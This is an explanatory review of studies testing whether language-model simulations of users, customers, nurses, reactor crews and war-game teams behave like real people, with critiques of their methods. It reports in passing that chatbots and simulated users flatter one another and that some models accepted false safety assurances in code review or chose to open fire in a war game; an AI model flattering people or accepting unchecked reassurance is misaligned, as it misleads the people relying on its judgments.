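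This looks like a new form of hyper-accuracy, because the excess knowledge affects how simulated people respond to someone else's answer. A simulated nurse built on Luna would probably object to wrong advice far too often, so the hospital would overestimate how much the nurse's check helps.

Part of the stance gap may come from how Huang defined pushback. After a challenge, 21.2% of Luna's messages said that the assistant had misunderstood the request ("I meant ..."), compared with 5.7% of real users' messages. Huang did not count these as pushback, but in about half of a sample of 40, the user was insisting in other words. Counting 30% to 50% of them as pushback reduces the gap to 5–8 points, and counting all of them removes it. The strong reaction to correctness remains either way.

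Other simulators came closer to the human difference between challenges and endorsements.

| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 points |
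| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 points |

The Claude figures come from only about 200 conversations, so the differences between those models are uncertain. Sonnet and Opus clearly reacted to disagreement, but they objected more than twice as often as people did. Sol, Sonnet and Opus also pushed back more when the assistant was wrong. A result for one GPT-6 model does not carry over even to its close relative, so a hospital would have to check the particular simulator it uses.

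### Limiting what the simulator knows

If excess knowledge causes the problem, an obvious remedy is to limit what the model draws on. Huang instructed Luna to use only knowledge that the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. Across 360 conversations, these instructions restored a human-like difference between challenges and endorsements, of 12 points compared with 10 for real users.

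Luna still checked facts despite the instruction. The difference in pushback between wrong and right replies fell only from 41 to 31 percentage points. Luna argued against its own character less often, pushing back on 41.3% of replies that endorsed incorrect views, down from 56.6%. But it still disputed 52.0% of incorrect challenges, compared with 53.7% before. The prompt also told Luna to react to disagreement, so the improvement may show only that it followed that instruction.

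Huang also tried showing Luna real users' replies from similar situations. The examples taught Luna how users write and brought its overall amount of pushback closer to the human level, but they didn't teach it when users object. Luna still objected about equally often to challenges and endorsements.

Most of these results depend on labels from language models. One model labelled whether the assistant had challenged or endorsed the user, and another, which was also one of the simulators, labelled pushback and correctness. No person labelled messages according to Huang's definitions. With a different judge model, the stance gap was near zero in a sample of 100 conversations, although with another it was still negative. When Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled the correctness of 150 challenges, real users' pushback roughly doubled when the assistant was wrong, from 14% to 27%, as did Luna's, from 25%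 to 50%. The evidence that Luna reacts strongly to correctness is therefore better than the evidence that real users hardly react to it.

### Agreement and flattery

Simulated users do better at reproducing which qualities people reward in an assistant. In PRISM-X, the experiment with four chatbots and a GPT-4o twin of each participant, Kirk and colleagues had another model score the chatbots' replies for flattery and other traits. Flattery, specific advice and longer replies each improved a chatbot's chances of ranking first by about as much with the twins as with people.

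The twins also reacted to flattery much as people did. When a chatbot's flattery rose by one point on a scale from 1 to 10, the user's flattery rose by about 0.06 points in the next message, for people and twins alike. This is a rare case of a simulated reaction matching a human one in both direction and size.

The twins still flattered the chatbot more than real users did, averaging 3.4 on the flattery scale against 1.2, because they kept praising it and agreeing with it. The chatbots also became more flattering after a real user's flattery but less so after a twin's. A team using simulations to study whether a chatbot and a user gradually talk each other into a bad decision would therefore see the wrong dynamics, even though the user's half of the exchange looks right.

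The twins were also strongly biased by the order in which the chatbots appeared in their prompt. They ranked the first chatbot best in 44.9% of trials and the last in only 7.2%. This bias probably helps explain why they picked their own person's favourite in only 32% of trials, when guessing would give 25%. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order, so the bias largely cancelled out in the overall ranking.

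### Giving up

People also stop replying. Huang's simulators had the option of writing nothing but rarely used it. A patient who abandons a triage chatbot halfway gets no advice, so a simulation in which everyone stays to the end can miss an important failure.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with people who were deciding whether to spend their own money. It used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for an adult child. Payments followed in 793 of the conversations. At three points in each of 374 conversations, a Claude model received the real conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another model then sorted the real and simulated messages into five stages, from resisting to deciding to buy.

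| Customer's next message | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Non-buyers: resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Non-buyers: considering the purchase | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Buyers: resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Buyers: considering the purchase | 33.7% | 46.6% |

Simulated non-buyers expressed about half as much resistance as real ones and considered the purchase nearly twice as often. One simulated customer asked "How much?" where the real one wrote "Busy". Chen describes the simulation of buyers as almost exact, which is too generous, because simulated buyers also considered the purchase 13 points more often than real ones. A second simulator, a DeepSeek model, gave similar results.

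The simulated customers' reactions to pressure were especially unrealistic. After a sales pitch, real customers considered the purchase in 45% of their messages, compared with 75% for simulated customers. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. A company that trained its sales agent on these simulated customers would teach it to push real customers who want to leave.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive. On a scale with one point for each of the five stages, non-buyers went from 0.40 points too keen to 0.10 points too keen, while buyers went from 0.09 points too keen to 0.19 points too reluctant. Chen concludes that the instruction moved the error from one group to the other and that prompting can't solve the problem.

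That conclusion goes too far, because even a perfect simulator would show this pattern. Its only input is the conversation so far, which doesn't reveal who will eventually buy. Suppose that after identical conversations, half of the customers write "busy" and never buy, while the other half ask about the price and buy. A perfect simulator would write "busy" half the time for each group. Its customers would seem too keen compared with the non-buyers and too reluctant compared with the buyers, even though the overall mix of replies was right. Chen's instruction may therefore have fixed most of the problem. This does not explain the results with the ordinary prompt, where simulated customers were too keen in both groups.

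Another limit of the study is that it compares only messages that customers sent. A customer who closes the app without replying leaves no message to compare, so the study measures reluctance better than it measures whether customers leave.

### Working under load

*Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can forecast how demanding people will find a task. The researchers used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire people fill in after a task, rating it from 0 to 100 on six scales, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. They had 162 people draft emails, shop on a website or solve a mystery with a chatbot. Each person did an ordinary version of the task, one with more complex content and one with poor presentation.

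Gemini 3.1 Pro then forecast the ratings. Its forecasts were best when it played the role of a person and did the task first, instead of only reading the materials. Forecasts made this way reached a correlation of 0.834 with people's average ratings on the chatbot task. Some of that correlation is easy to achieve, because the calculation pools all six scales and any model can guess that a chat takes more mental than physical effort. The totals over the six scales, out of 600, show how well the model distinguished the versions.

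| Task | Rated by | Ordinary | Complex content | Poor presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | People | 288 | 318 | 308 |
| Email | Model | 57 | 92 | 112 |
| Website | People | 122 | 158 | 201 |
| Website | Model | 119 | 185 | 150 |
| Chatbot | People | 277 | 345 | 314 |
| Chatbot | Model | 102 | 138 | 133 |

The model always rated the two altered versions as harder than the ordinary one. But on the website, people rated poor presentation as the most demanding, while the model rated complex content highest. The badly presented site showed a product's name only when the pointer was over it, and the model's explanations did not mention this. The order was also reversed for emails, but the difference between people's ratings there was small enough to be chance. A hospital could reasonably use such forecasts to notice that a new screen makes work harder, but not to choose between two new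 screens.

The model also greatly underestimated the effort of both text-based tasks, and its forecasts hardly varied. For the ordinary email task, the standard errors that Kuo and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 140 points for people's totals and only about 10 for the model's. The simulation therefore doesn't show which people are close to being overwhelmed.

Even perfect predictions of these ratings would not predict errors, because people can keep their error rate low under heavy demand by trying harder, as Kuo and colleagues point out. A model can also predict a mental demand rating of 90 for the sixtieth patient of the shift and then assess that patient as accurately as the first.

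For a safety claim, tiredness has to change what the simulated nurse does. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) does this without a language model. It describes a method for dividing cases between an AI system and a human expert, and represents the expert by a formula:

error probability = 1 − w(ρ)

Here ρ is the work the expert has done so far and w is the expert's accuracy at that point. Accuracy rises during a warm-up period and then falls along an S-shaped curve. If a nurse's accuracy were 90% after ten patients and 70% after sixty, the chance of an error would triple from 10% to 30%. The researchers assumed the curve's shape based on psychological theory, and their formula leaves out recovery during short breaks. To use the formula, the hospital would have to measure how its own nurses' errors change over a shift.

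Leaving out fatigue probably makes a simulated check look too good. A review that Recchia and colleagues cite found that mental load worsens automation bias, so tired nurses may miss more of the tool's errors while a simulated nurse's performance stays the same.

### A model's own trust in tools

Language models also trust tools when nobody has asked them to imitate a person. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models review code for security flaws with notes from an automatic code checker. Some notes were false, describing a missing safety check as present (a *false assurance*) or an existing one as missing (a *false alarm*).

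The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed pieces of code when the notes were true, but only 64% when the notes gave false assurances about the same operations. Other models lost up to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy and sometimes improved it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. When the researchers asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it had been able to recognise most of the false assurances but had not checked them.

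Liu and Gao compare this to automation bias in people, and it closely resembles a nurse's error of omission. But these models were acting as themselves. If a simulated nurse accepts a false "no sign of sepsis", the cause may be the model's own tendency to trust reassurance rather than any knowledge of how nurses behave.

The difference matters when the hospital changes something. In Liu and Gao's final test, showing deepseek-chat the results of a separate check raised its accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, while a second model gained only 6 points, which could be chance. If two models respond so differently to the same safeguard, neither result is strong evidence about nurses. A new version of the underlying model could also change the simulated acceptance rate even though the nurses had not changed.

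A safety team can partly separate the simulated user's trust from the model's own by running the same cases with no persona, with a novice nurse and with an experienced nurse. If the acceptance rate stays the same, the persona has no effect and the team is measuring the model's own trust. If the rate changes, the team still needs figures from real novices and experts to judge whether the change is the right size. The ordinary prompt in Wang and Hu's study did not describe the person making the decision, so their results may also partly reflect the models' own tendency to look things up.

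Simulated users are likely to respond to repeated false alarms differently from people. Research on automation that Liu and Gao cite found that false alarms often lead people to stop using a system. Liu and Gao's models examined each piece of code with no memory of earlier alarms. A nurse who has dismissed forty false sepsis alerts in a week may dismiss the forty-first without looking, but a simulated nurse with no memory of those alerts will probably check it.

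## Re-enacting nuclear accidents with simulated crews

Each nuclear accident happens to only one crew, so there is no second group of real people to compare a simulation with. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University used the historical record instead. They had crews of three language-model agents re-enact the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and checked whether the agents failed as the real operators had. The simulated crews at Three Mile Island took 133.8 minutes on average to find the fault, compared with the 138 minutes that Xiao and colleagues give for the real crew.

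Most of this close match probably comes from how the researchers steered the agents, which makes it weaker evidence that simulated crews err as real ones do.

### Why simulate a whole crew?

The project starts from a gap in human reliability analysis, the branch of engineering that estimates how often people will err in safety-critical work. The field mostly deals with one operator and one task at a time. In THERP, an older method, the dependence formulas make one person's error more likely after another's, but only by a fixed percentage that the analyst chooses in advance. A newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, which the US nuclear regulator introduced around 2020, divides operators' work into five functions. The only social one is coordination between teams, as Hildebrandt and Arigi explain in *From Checklists to Chatbots* (2025).

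None of this describes a junior operator who sees the problem and stays silent, or a crew whose members talk one another into the same wrong explanation. Agents that talk to each other could in principle reproduce both behaviors. Xiao and colleagues hope eventually to feed results such as the length of a crew's delay into the risk calculations for nuclear plants.

### The accident at Three Mile Island

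The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the official US inquiry, reconstructed the events. At 4 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to let steam out, as intended. It should have closed after 13 seconds but stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed.

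Cooling water escaped for the next 2 hours and 22 minutes. Steam bubbles formed in the reactor and pushed water into the pressurizer, a tank whose water level the operators used to judge how full the system was. The level rose while the system was emptying. The operators had learned in training never to let the system fill completely, so they cut the emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The core overheated and was severely damaged.

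The pipe leading from the valve reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure gave 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But the pipe had already been running hot for some time because of a small leak, and more than 100 alarms had gone off within minutes. At 6:22, the crew stopped the loss of water by shutting the block valve, a second valve on the same line.

### How the simulation works

Each simulated crew has a leader, a coordinator and an operator. All three run on the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and differ only in their role prompts. Each prompt describes the person's knowledge, responsibilities, place in the hierarchy and responses to stress. The prompted stress responses can include a tendency to defer to authority or to hold on to an explanation once the crew has adopted it.

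The Three Mile Island simulation has 15 rounds, each representing about ten minutes, and the Chernobyl simulation has 12, each representing about two minutes. At the start of each round, the software reports what happened to the plant at that point in history. The leader, the coordinator and the operator then speak in that order, each after reading the whole conversation so far.

The plant events follow a fixed timeline that the agents' decisions do not affect, as Xiao and colleagues describe it. If a simulated crew shut the block valve after 40 minutes, the next announcements would still describe a reactor losing water, suggesting to the crew that the valve had not been the problem.

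After each round, a *moderator* agent reads what the crew has said. It checks whether each agent is acting in character, whether the real person is known to have behaved that way at that stage of the accident, and whether the agent's level of concern suits the moment. If an agent fails any of these checks, the moderator sends it a note correcting its behaviour for the next round. The other agents never see the note, and it does not appear in the transcript.

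When the run is over, a *report agent* reads the transcript and scores five measures:

- *Decision delay* is the time until someone first names the correct diagnosis or recovery action.
- The *incorrect-procedure rate* is the share of decisions and remarks about procedures that were wrong or misleading.
- *Communication suppression* is the extent to which crew members keep safety concerns to themselves or have them dismissed.
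- The *authority cascade* records whether pressure from the leader passes through the coordinator to the operator.
- *Frame lock* rates, from 0 to 10, how firmly the crew holds on to a wrong explanation.

### What counted as a match

Xiao and colleagues used accounts of the accidents to set an acceptance range for each measure, and a run passed only if it fell within every range that applied. They simulated Three Mile Island 30 times and Chernobyl 20 times. In eight of these runs, the report agent failed to produce a complete set of scores, which left 23 valid runs for Three Mile Island and 19 for Chernobyl.

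| Measure | Three Mile Island: accepted | Three Mile Island: 23 runs | Chernobyl: accepted | Chernobyl: 19 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision delay | 100–170 minutes | 130–140 minutes, average 133.8 | No recovery | No recovery in any run |
| Incorrect-procedure rate | 25–50% | 0–100%, average 36.9% | 20% or less | 0–100%, average 36.1% |
| Communication suppression | 90% or more | 100% in every run | 90% or more | 100% in every run |
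| Frame lock | 3 or more | 3–8, average 4.4 | Not used | 0–2, average 0.2 |
| Authority cascade | Not used | 11 runs | Present | 19 runs |

Ten runs passed for each accident, giving pass rates of 43.5% and 52.6%. Xiao and colleagues regard this as a demanding result because a run had to satisfy several criteria at once. But all 22 failed runs failed only on the incorrect-procedure rate, so the pass rate is just the share of runs in which that score fell within its range. A number picked at random between 0 and 100 would fall within that range 25% of the time for Three Mile Island and about 20% of the time for Chernobyl.

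The researchers blame the scoring. Runs with very different incorrect-procedure rates had similar delays, so they conclude that the crews behaved consistently while the report agent scored their procedures inconsistently. They therefore call the pass rates conservative. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the other results, because the same report agent scored the delay and the suppression of dissent. Even consistent scores could be wrong, for example if the agent gave every story about a famous accident the top mark for suppression.

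The main comparison with history also uses only the runs that passed. In those runs, the incorrect-procedure rate at Chernobyl averaged 8.3%, within the historical estimate of 0–15%. The average over all valid runs was 36.1%, and leaving out every run above 20% was bound to lower it.

It is unclear what counts as an incorrect procedure, which may be part of the difficulty. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, calculations made after the Chernobyl accident showed that the reactor's safety margin just before the test was equivalent to eight control rods, when operating procedures required at least 15. Xiao and colleagues still expect a low incorrect-procedure rate at Chernobyl, because they see the crew as carrying out a flawed plan rather than misunderstanding one. A scorer who counted the breach of the limit would get a much higher rate from the same transcript.

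### A delay measured in ten-minute steps

In the runs that passed, the average delay was 134.8 minutes, 2.3% below the historical 138. Xiao and colleagues call this near-historical accuracy and consider it unlikely to be chance. But the difference is about three minutes, which is shorter than a single ten-minute round.

The spread of the results suggests that the measurement is coarse. All 23 delays were between 130 and 140 minutes, with a standard deviation of 4.9 minutes. That is almost the largest standard deviation possible for that range and an average of 133.8, so nearly every run must have scored either 130 or 140. For instance, fourteen runs at 130 and nine at 140 would give almost exactly the reported figures. The average therefore reflects how many crews found the fault in one round rather than the next.

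The historical figure is uncertain by a similar amount. By the President's Commission's timings, the relief valve opened seconds after 4:00 and the crew shut the block valve at 6:22, a delay of about 142 minutes. The upper limit of the acceptance range is 170 minutes, but the simulation ends after 150, so no crew could fail by finding the fault too late.

Two-minute rounds are too coarse for Chernobyl as well. According to the World Nuclear Association, the test started at 1:23:04 and the emergency shutdown button was pressed 36 seconds later, at 1:23:40, so the crew's last decision falls within a single round. Xiao and colleagues' historical benchmark is that the crew took no corrective action before the explosion. This omits the shutdown command, although according to one view, inserting the control rods triggered the power surge.

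### The hidden moderator

The project's central claim is that the failures emerge from the agents' interaction without anyone scripting them. Xiao and colleagues attribute the delay at Three Mile Island to "role-conditioned multi-agent interaction alone". But the moderator was on in every run, and a few paragraphs later they acknowledge that the results reflect both the role prompts and the moderator's interventions.

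The moderator corrected three kinds of departure from history: agents finding the fault or starting to fix it too early (*premature escalation*), agents replacing the real crew's mistaken explanation with a better one (*rational override*), and junior agents firmly challenging senior ones (*authority inversion*).

| Reason for correction | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|
| Premature escalation | 18.1%, mainly rounds 4–8 | 1.8%, mainly rounds 5–9 |
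| Rational override | 22.5%, mainly rounds 9–12 | 13.9%, mainly rounds 8–11 |
| Authority inversion | 8.9%, mainly rounds 9–13 | 7.9%, mainly rounds 7–9 |

The base of these percentages is unclear. Xiao and colleagues describe the 22.5% as a share of all the moderator's interventions, but then the figures for each accident should add up to 100%, and they add up to 49.5% and 23.6%. If they are shares of the agents' turns, the moderator corrected up to half of all turns in the Three Mile Island simulation. It would then be hard to agree with the researchers that the moderator made only light, targeted corrections.

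Xiao and colleagues say that no agent had instructions to suppress its own dissent, and they treat the 100% suppression score as an emergent social effect. But the role prompts could include deference to authority, and when a junior agent challenged a senior one anyway, the moderator told it to stop. The result shows that the agents followed these instructions, but not how often operators in a real hierarchy keep quiet.

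The delay has a similar explanation. In the Three Mile Island simulation, the moderator mostly corrected rational override in rounds 9 to 12, which cover roughly minutes 80 to 120. The crews found the fault at 130 or 140 minutes, soon after those corrections became less frequent. The moderator was supposed to object whenever an agent got ahead of its historical counterpart, so the simulated crews probably found the fault when the moderator let them.

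The delay is defined as ending when someone first names the right diagnosis or action. If an agent did so in round 5, the delay should have been about 50 minutes, but no run had a delay below 130 minutes. The moderator acts only after an agent has spoken, and its note affects the next round, so an early diagnosis would remain in the transcript. Either the early remarks fell short of a correct diagnosis, or the report agent missed them, perhaps because it ran on the same model as the crew and also had information about how the events ended.

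The moderator compares each agent with the documented behaviour of the person it plays, so it has access to the outcome that the simulation is supposed to produce. Xiao and colleagues defend it as a stand-in for the unspoken rules and social pressure of a control room. Real crews do face such pressure, and a model's role prompt may well convey too little of it. But real pressure does not depend on information about what the right answer is or when the crew will reach it.

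### What the agents did without correction

Xiao and colleagues treat their most informative result as a technical obstacle. In pilot runs without the moderator, the agents found the fault or began to recover "substantially earlier" than the real crew had. The researchers give no figures for these runs, but they conclude from the corrections that the tendency towards the rational answer is intrinsic to how current language models play roles and does not come from the wording of a particular prompt.

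A simulated operator from 1979 is hyper-accurate because it can draw on what engineers learned from the accident. The gap in knowledge is especially large for Three Mile Island. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Mike Derivan argues that even the reactor's manufacturer did not then understand how the plant would respond to a leak from the top of the pressurizer. The manufacturer's training assumed that pressure and water level would fall together. The training data of a current model probably includes many explanations of why they did not.

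Language models can have detailed knowledge of nuclear plants and of how operators should respond to accidents. Hildebrandt and Arigi asked Claude Opus 4.1 to write two scenarios about a burst tube in a steam generator, without giving it any plant documents. It produced realistic procedures, alarms and time limits, including the control-room signals that reveal a stuck-open valve, though some of the settings may have come from different plants.

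Accounts of an accident in a model's training data can distort a re-enactment in two ways. A model given the name Zewe or Dyatlov can reproduce the operators' recorded actions, which makes the simulation match history more closely than it should. It can also act on the correct diagnosis too early. The pilot runs suggest that the second effect was stronger, at least for Three Mile Island.

The moderator would be of no use for a new reactor design, because there is no history for the agents to follow. Engineers would have to run the simulation without it, and the pilot runs without it did not reproduce the crew's errors. If the agents found faults in the new control room as early as they did in the pilots, the engineers would overestimate how much time operators have to spare.

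### The wrong people in the control room

The simulated Three Mile Island crew also differs from the real one. In the simulation, William Zewe is the leader, Fred Scheimann is the coordinator, and George Kunder is the operator, who handles the controls and has the least authority.

The President's Commission names four men who dealt with the early stages: shift supervisor Zewe, shift foreman Scheimann, and control-room operators Edward Frederick and Craig Faust. Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, was called in and arrived at about 4:45, when the valve had been open for three quarters of an hour. The simulation therefore gives the most junior role to Kunder, a senior manager who was not there at the start, and leaves out both operators, including Frederick, who cut back the emergency cooling water.

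It also leaves out the people who may have ended the crisis. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *TMI Investigation Interview of Mr. Brian A. Mehler* (1979), Mehler, a supervisor called in to help, said he arrived at about 5:45. He used the computer to check the temperatures behind the relief valves and saw that one was roughly 26 degrees higher than the others. He took this as a sign of a leak and told Scheimann to close the block valve, and pressure began to recover. The crew then told him they had already checked those temperatures and seen no difference.

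The President's Commission did not settle who deserved credit for closing the block valve. Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer at the site, recalled asking on a conference call shortly after 6:00 whether the valve was shut. Frederick said in one account that a supervisor from the next shift suggested closing it, and in another that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try.

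According to most of these accounts, the leak stopped because someone from outside the original crew asked a question or took a fresh look at the readings. A simulation with three fixed agents who read the same conversation from beginning to end cannot reproduce this. The simulated crew may find the fault at the same time as the real one, but in a different way. An engineer who relied on the simulation could easily overlook one of the accident's more useful lessons, the value of bringing in someone who has not yet settled on an explanation.

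Frederick's second account raises doubt about whether the 138 minutes measure how long the crew took to diagnose the problem. If they closed the valve as a last resort, the action was lucky and did not follow from a diagnosis. They did not restore the emergency cooling water for almost another hour, which supports this reading.

### Was there any dissent to suppress?

Xiao and colleagues take the historical level of suppression at Three Mile Island to be about 100%. The official account contains at least one counterexample. Frederick, one of the most junior men in the room, heard that there was deep water in the basement of the reactor building. He recommended turning off the pumps that were sending it to another building, because the water might be radioactive. The pumps stopped at about 4:39.

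The crew's main error does not seem to have involved silenced objections either. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. Derivan was the shift supervisor, and his crew also cut back the emergency cooling water. All five licensed operators involved thought this was right, and their training had taught them to do it. An operator who let the system fill completely could fail the manufacturer's certification exam.

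Derivan has an interest in defending operators who did what he did. But the President's Commission also found that the training was deficient, that some emergency procedures were inadequate and that the operators were conditioned to watch the water level. The two crews never worked together, yet they made the same error 18 months apart. Their errors were dependent because they had a shared cause, like the faults that separate programmers introduced when writing the same program.

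The right remedy depends on why the crew failed. If junior operators kept quiet, the plant should train them to speak up. If everyone had learned the same wrong rule, speaking up would have changed little, and the plant should correct the rule and fit a light that shows the valve's real position. A simulation that reports 100% suppression in every run points to training operators to speak up, whatever caused the crew's failure.

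### What matching a known accident proves

Xiao and colleagues argue that the historical record is the only ground truth for an accident, and that a method that cannot reproduce it offers little assurance about the future. A simulation that fails this test does deserve suspicion. But passing is much weaker evidence when the researchers have used the known outcome to correct the simulation, because the validation is then circular.

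The value of a match depends on how likely it would have been if the simulation were wrong:

odds that the simulation is faithful, after a match = odds before × (chance of a match if it is faithful) / (chance of a match if it is not)

Suppose a faithful simulation would give a delay within the accepted range 90% of the time, and an unfaithful one would do so only 10% of the time. A match then multiplies the odds that the simulation is faithful by nine. But if the moderator makes even an unfaithful simulation match 90% of the time, a match doesn't change those odds.

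The choice of accidents causes a separate problem. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl are famous because their crews failed, and Xiao and colleagues simulated no crew that recovered. Estimating how often crews fail requires counting successes as well as failures. A simulation whose crews always failed would reproduce every well-known accident but would be useless for that estimate.

Davis-Besse provides a comparison with Three Mile Island. For about the first 20 minutes after the relief valve stuck open, the plant and crew behaved almost exactly as at Three Mile Island. Then Derivan realised what was happening, and the crew shut the block valve. The two events are not perfectly comparable, because Davis-Besse was running at only 9% of full power, which left more room for error. Even so, the real crews took about 20 minutes to stop the leak at Davis-Besse and more than 140 at Three Mile Island,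 while the simulated Three Mile Island crews all took between 130 and 140.

Xiao and colleagues present this consistency as evidence that the result is robust. But if 23 real crews had faced the same fault, some would probably have noticed the hot pipe early and others might never have noticed it. A faithful simulation of a single accident should therefore miss the historical value in many of its runs. Near-identical results are a sign of poor spread fidelity, and they would be dangerous in a risk calculation, which depends on how long the slowest crews might take.

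A hospital could make the same mistake if it re-enacted a known case in which a nurse accepted a triage tool's wrong advice about a patient with sepsis, and sent the simulated nurse a private note whenever it doubted the advice. The simulated nurse would then miss the sepsis at about the same point as the real nurse in every run, but the hospital would learn nothing about whether a nurse would make the same error with the next patient.

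### A better test

The easiest improvement is to run the simulation without the moderator and publish the results. Xiao and colleagues have already done such pilot runs, so they could report how early the agents found the fault and how much the runs differed. A more limited moderator, with no information about what the real crew did, could still stop agents from inventing instruments or forgetting their jobs. Comparing runs with no moderator, the limited moderator and the original one would show how much each contributes to the 134 minutes.

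The incidents should also be new to the model. Changing the names is not enough, because the model could still recognise a stuck relief valve with a misleading light. The best material would be unpublished recordings of crews in a full-scale training simulator. Researchers have also used such simulators to test the established methods of estimating human error. The simulators respond to the crew's actions, so a simulated crew would need a plant model that does the same. Researchers can also give several real crews the same fault and measure how much they differ.

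The re-enactments have to include crews that succeeded as well as crews that failed. Davis-Besse is a convenient first check, although the model may have read about it. Given the events there, the simulated crews should often find the leak within about half an hour. If they again took 130 minutes, the delay would clearly come from the set-up. If they found the leak equally fast at both plants, the simulation would be missing whatever kept the second crew from seeing it.

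People should do the scoring, using checklists drawn from the plant's emergency procedures. Xiao and colleagues suggest such checklists and expert review for the incorrect-procedure rate, but the other measures need them too. At least two reviewers should score each transcript separately, without knowing whether the crew was real or simulated or how the incident ended. Hildebrandt and Arigi's findings support using human scorers. They had Claude Opus 4.1 do a full error analysis of its own scenarios, and two experts in the method found that it had skipped required steps, mixed up terms from different methods and drawn conclusions about the main causes of failure before calculating any probabilities.

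The researchers should record the simulation's predictions before they see how the real crews did. They should then compare the spread of the simulated and real crews' delays, as well as the average.

The same exercises could test whether the simulation responds correctly to a change in design. Half the real crews would work with a light that shows only the signal sent to the valve, and half with one that shows the valve's actual position. If the position light saves the real crews 25 minutes but the simulated crews only two, the simulation has failed at the task a control-room designer would most want it for. Such a gap might arise because the simulated crews already suspect the valve.

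## War games, emergency planning and simulated organisations

Researchers can put many groups of people through the same invented crisis, which they cannot do with a historical accident, and then put simulated groups through it too. They can then test whether simulated people act as real ones do when the outcome depends on argument, rank and what each person knows.

### A war game with national-security experts

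*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test with 214 people from the military, government, intelligence services and universities. The participants formed 48 teams, which advised the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. In the first of two moves, a swarm of small Chinese militia vessels confronts an American carrier group, and the team recommends rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team plans a response. The teams had 21 possible actions across the two moves.

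GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams of six playing the same game, with 80 games for each version of the prompt. A single model wrote each team's whole discussion and its decisions.

The simulated teams broadly resembled the human ones. Both people and models changed their responses when China escalated, and neither reacted to the weapon's accuracy. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as people did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. "About as often" means that the difference was not statistically significant, which is a weak test of similarity with only 48 human teams. If half of those teams chose an action, the simulated share could differ by up to about 18 percentage points and still count as a match.

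The count also gives every action the same weight. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, but it was more likely than the other two models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the weapon operate fully automatically. GPT-3.5 opened fire more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation.

The discussions were the least human part of the simulations. Simulated players made short statements, rarely disagreed and hardly responded to one another except to agree. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony", and it persisted when the prompt stressed that players had to reach agreement through discussion. Longer discussions brought the aggressiveness of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human level but moved the number of actions further from it. A research team could therefore make one result look right by choosing a discussion length that makes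 another look worse.

The players' backgrounds did not significantly change the teams' choices either. The researchers varied age, gender and profession, and even described everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath. A hospital that relied on such personas to represent cautious and reckless nurses would in effect be testing the same team repeatedly.

Early restraint also had less lasting influence on most of the simulated teams than on human teams. Human teams that began by de-escalating took aggressive action in the second move 65% of the time, compared with 94% for those that began aggressively. The figures for GPT-4o were 86% and 100%. GPT-4 was closer to the human teams, at 73% and 99%, and the difference could be due to chance.

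All three models are now several generations old, so their preferences for particular actions are mainly of historical interest. The two later models held better discussions than GPT-3.5, as Lamparth and colleagues expected of more capable models, but fewer of their actions matched those of the human players. Better dialogue therefore does not guarantee more humanlike decisions.

### How small errors grow in a group

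Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation* that a simulated group can be inaccurate even if each individual in it is believable. One reason is that people react to each other, so a slight error about one person can change what everyone else does.

Suppose ten nurses at a ward meeting all doubt the triage tool. One will say so unprompted, another will speak after hearing one colleague, a third after hearing two, and so on up to a nurse who needs to hear nine. All ten speak. Now suppose a simulation gets only one of them wrong, making the second nurse wait for two colleagues instead of one. In the simulation, the first nurse speaks, nobody follows, and the hospital keeps the tool. The average number of colleagues a nurse needs to hear rose only from 4.5 to 4.6. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described chain reactions of this kind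 in the 1970s.

Homogeneity has the same effect. If every simulated nurse is close to average and waits for four or five colleagues to speak first, nobody speaks, even though the simulated nurses are no more timid on average than the real ones.

A simulation's errors also compound when information passes from person to person. If a warning about a patient survives 95% of real handovers and 99% of simulated ones, the simulation is off by only four percentage points per handover. But after ten handovers, the warning survives in about 60% of real cases and 90% of simulated ones.

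Sometimes errors in a simulation cancel out. In a simulated stadium, students might choose the east exit more often than real students would, and parents the west exit more often than real parents would, so that the total at each exit is still correct. The totals would be wrong for an event with fewer parents.

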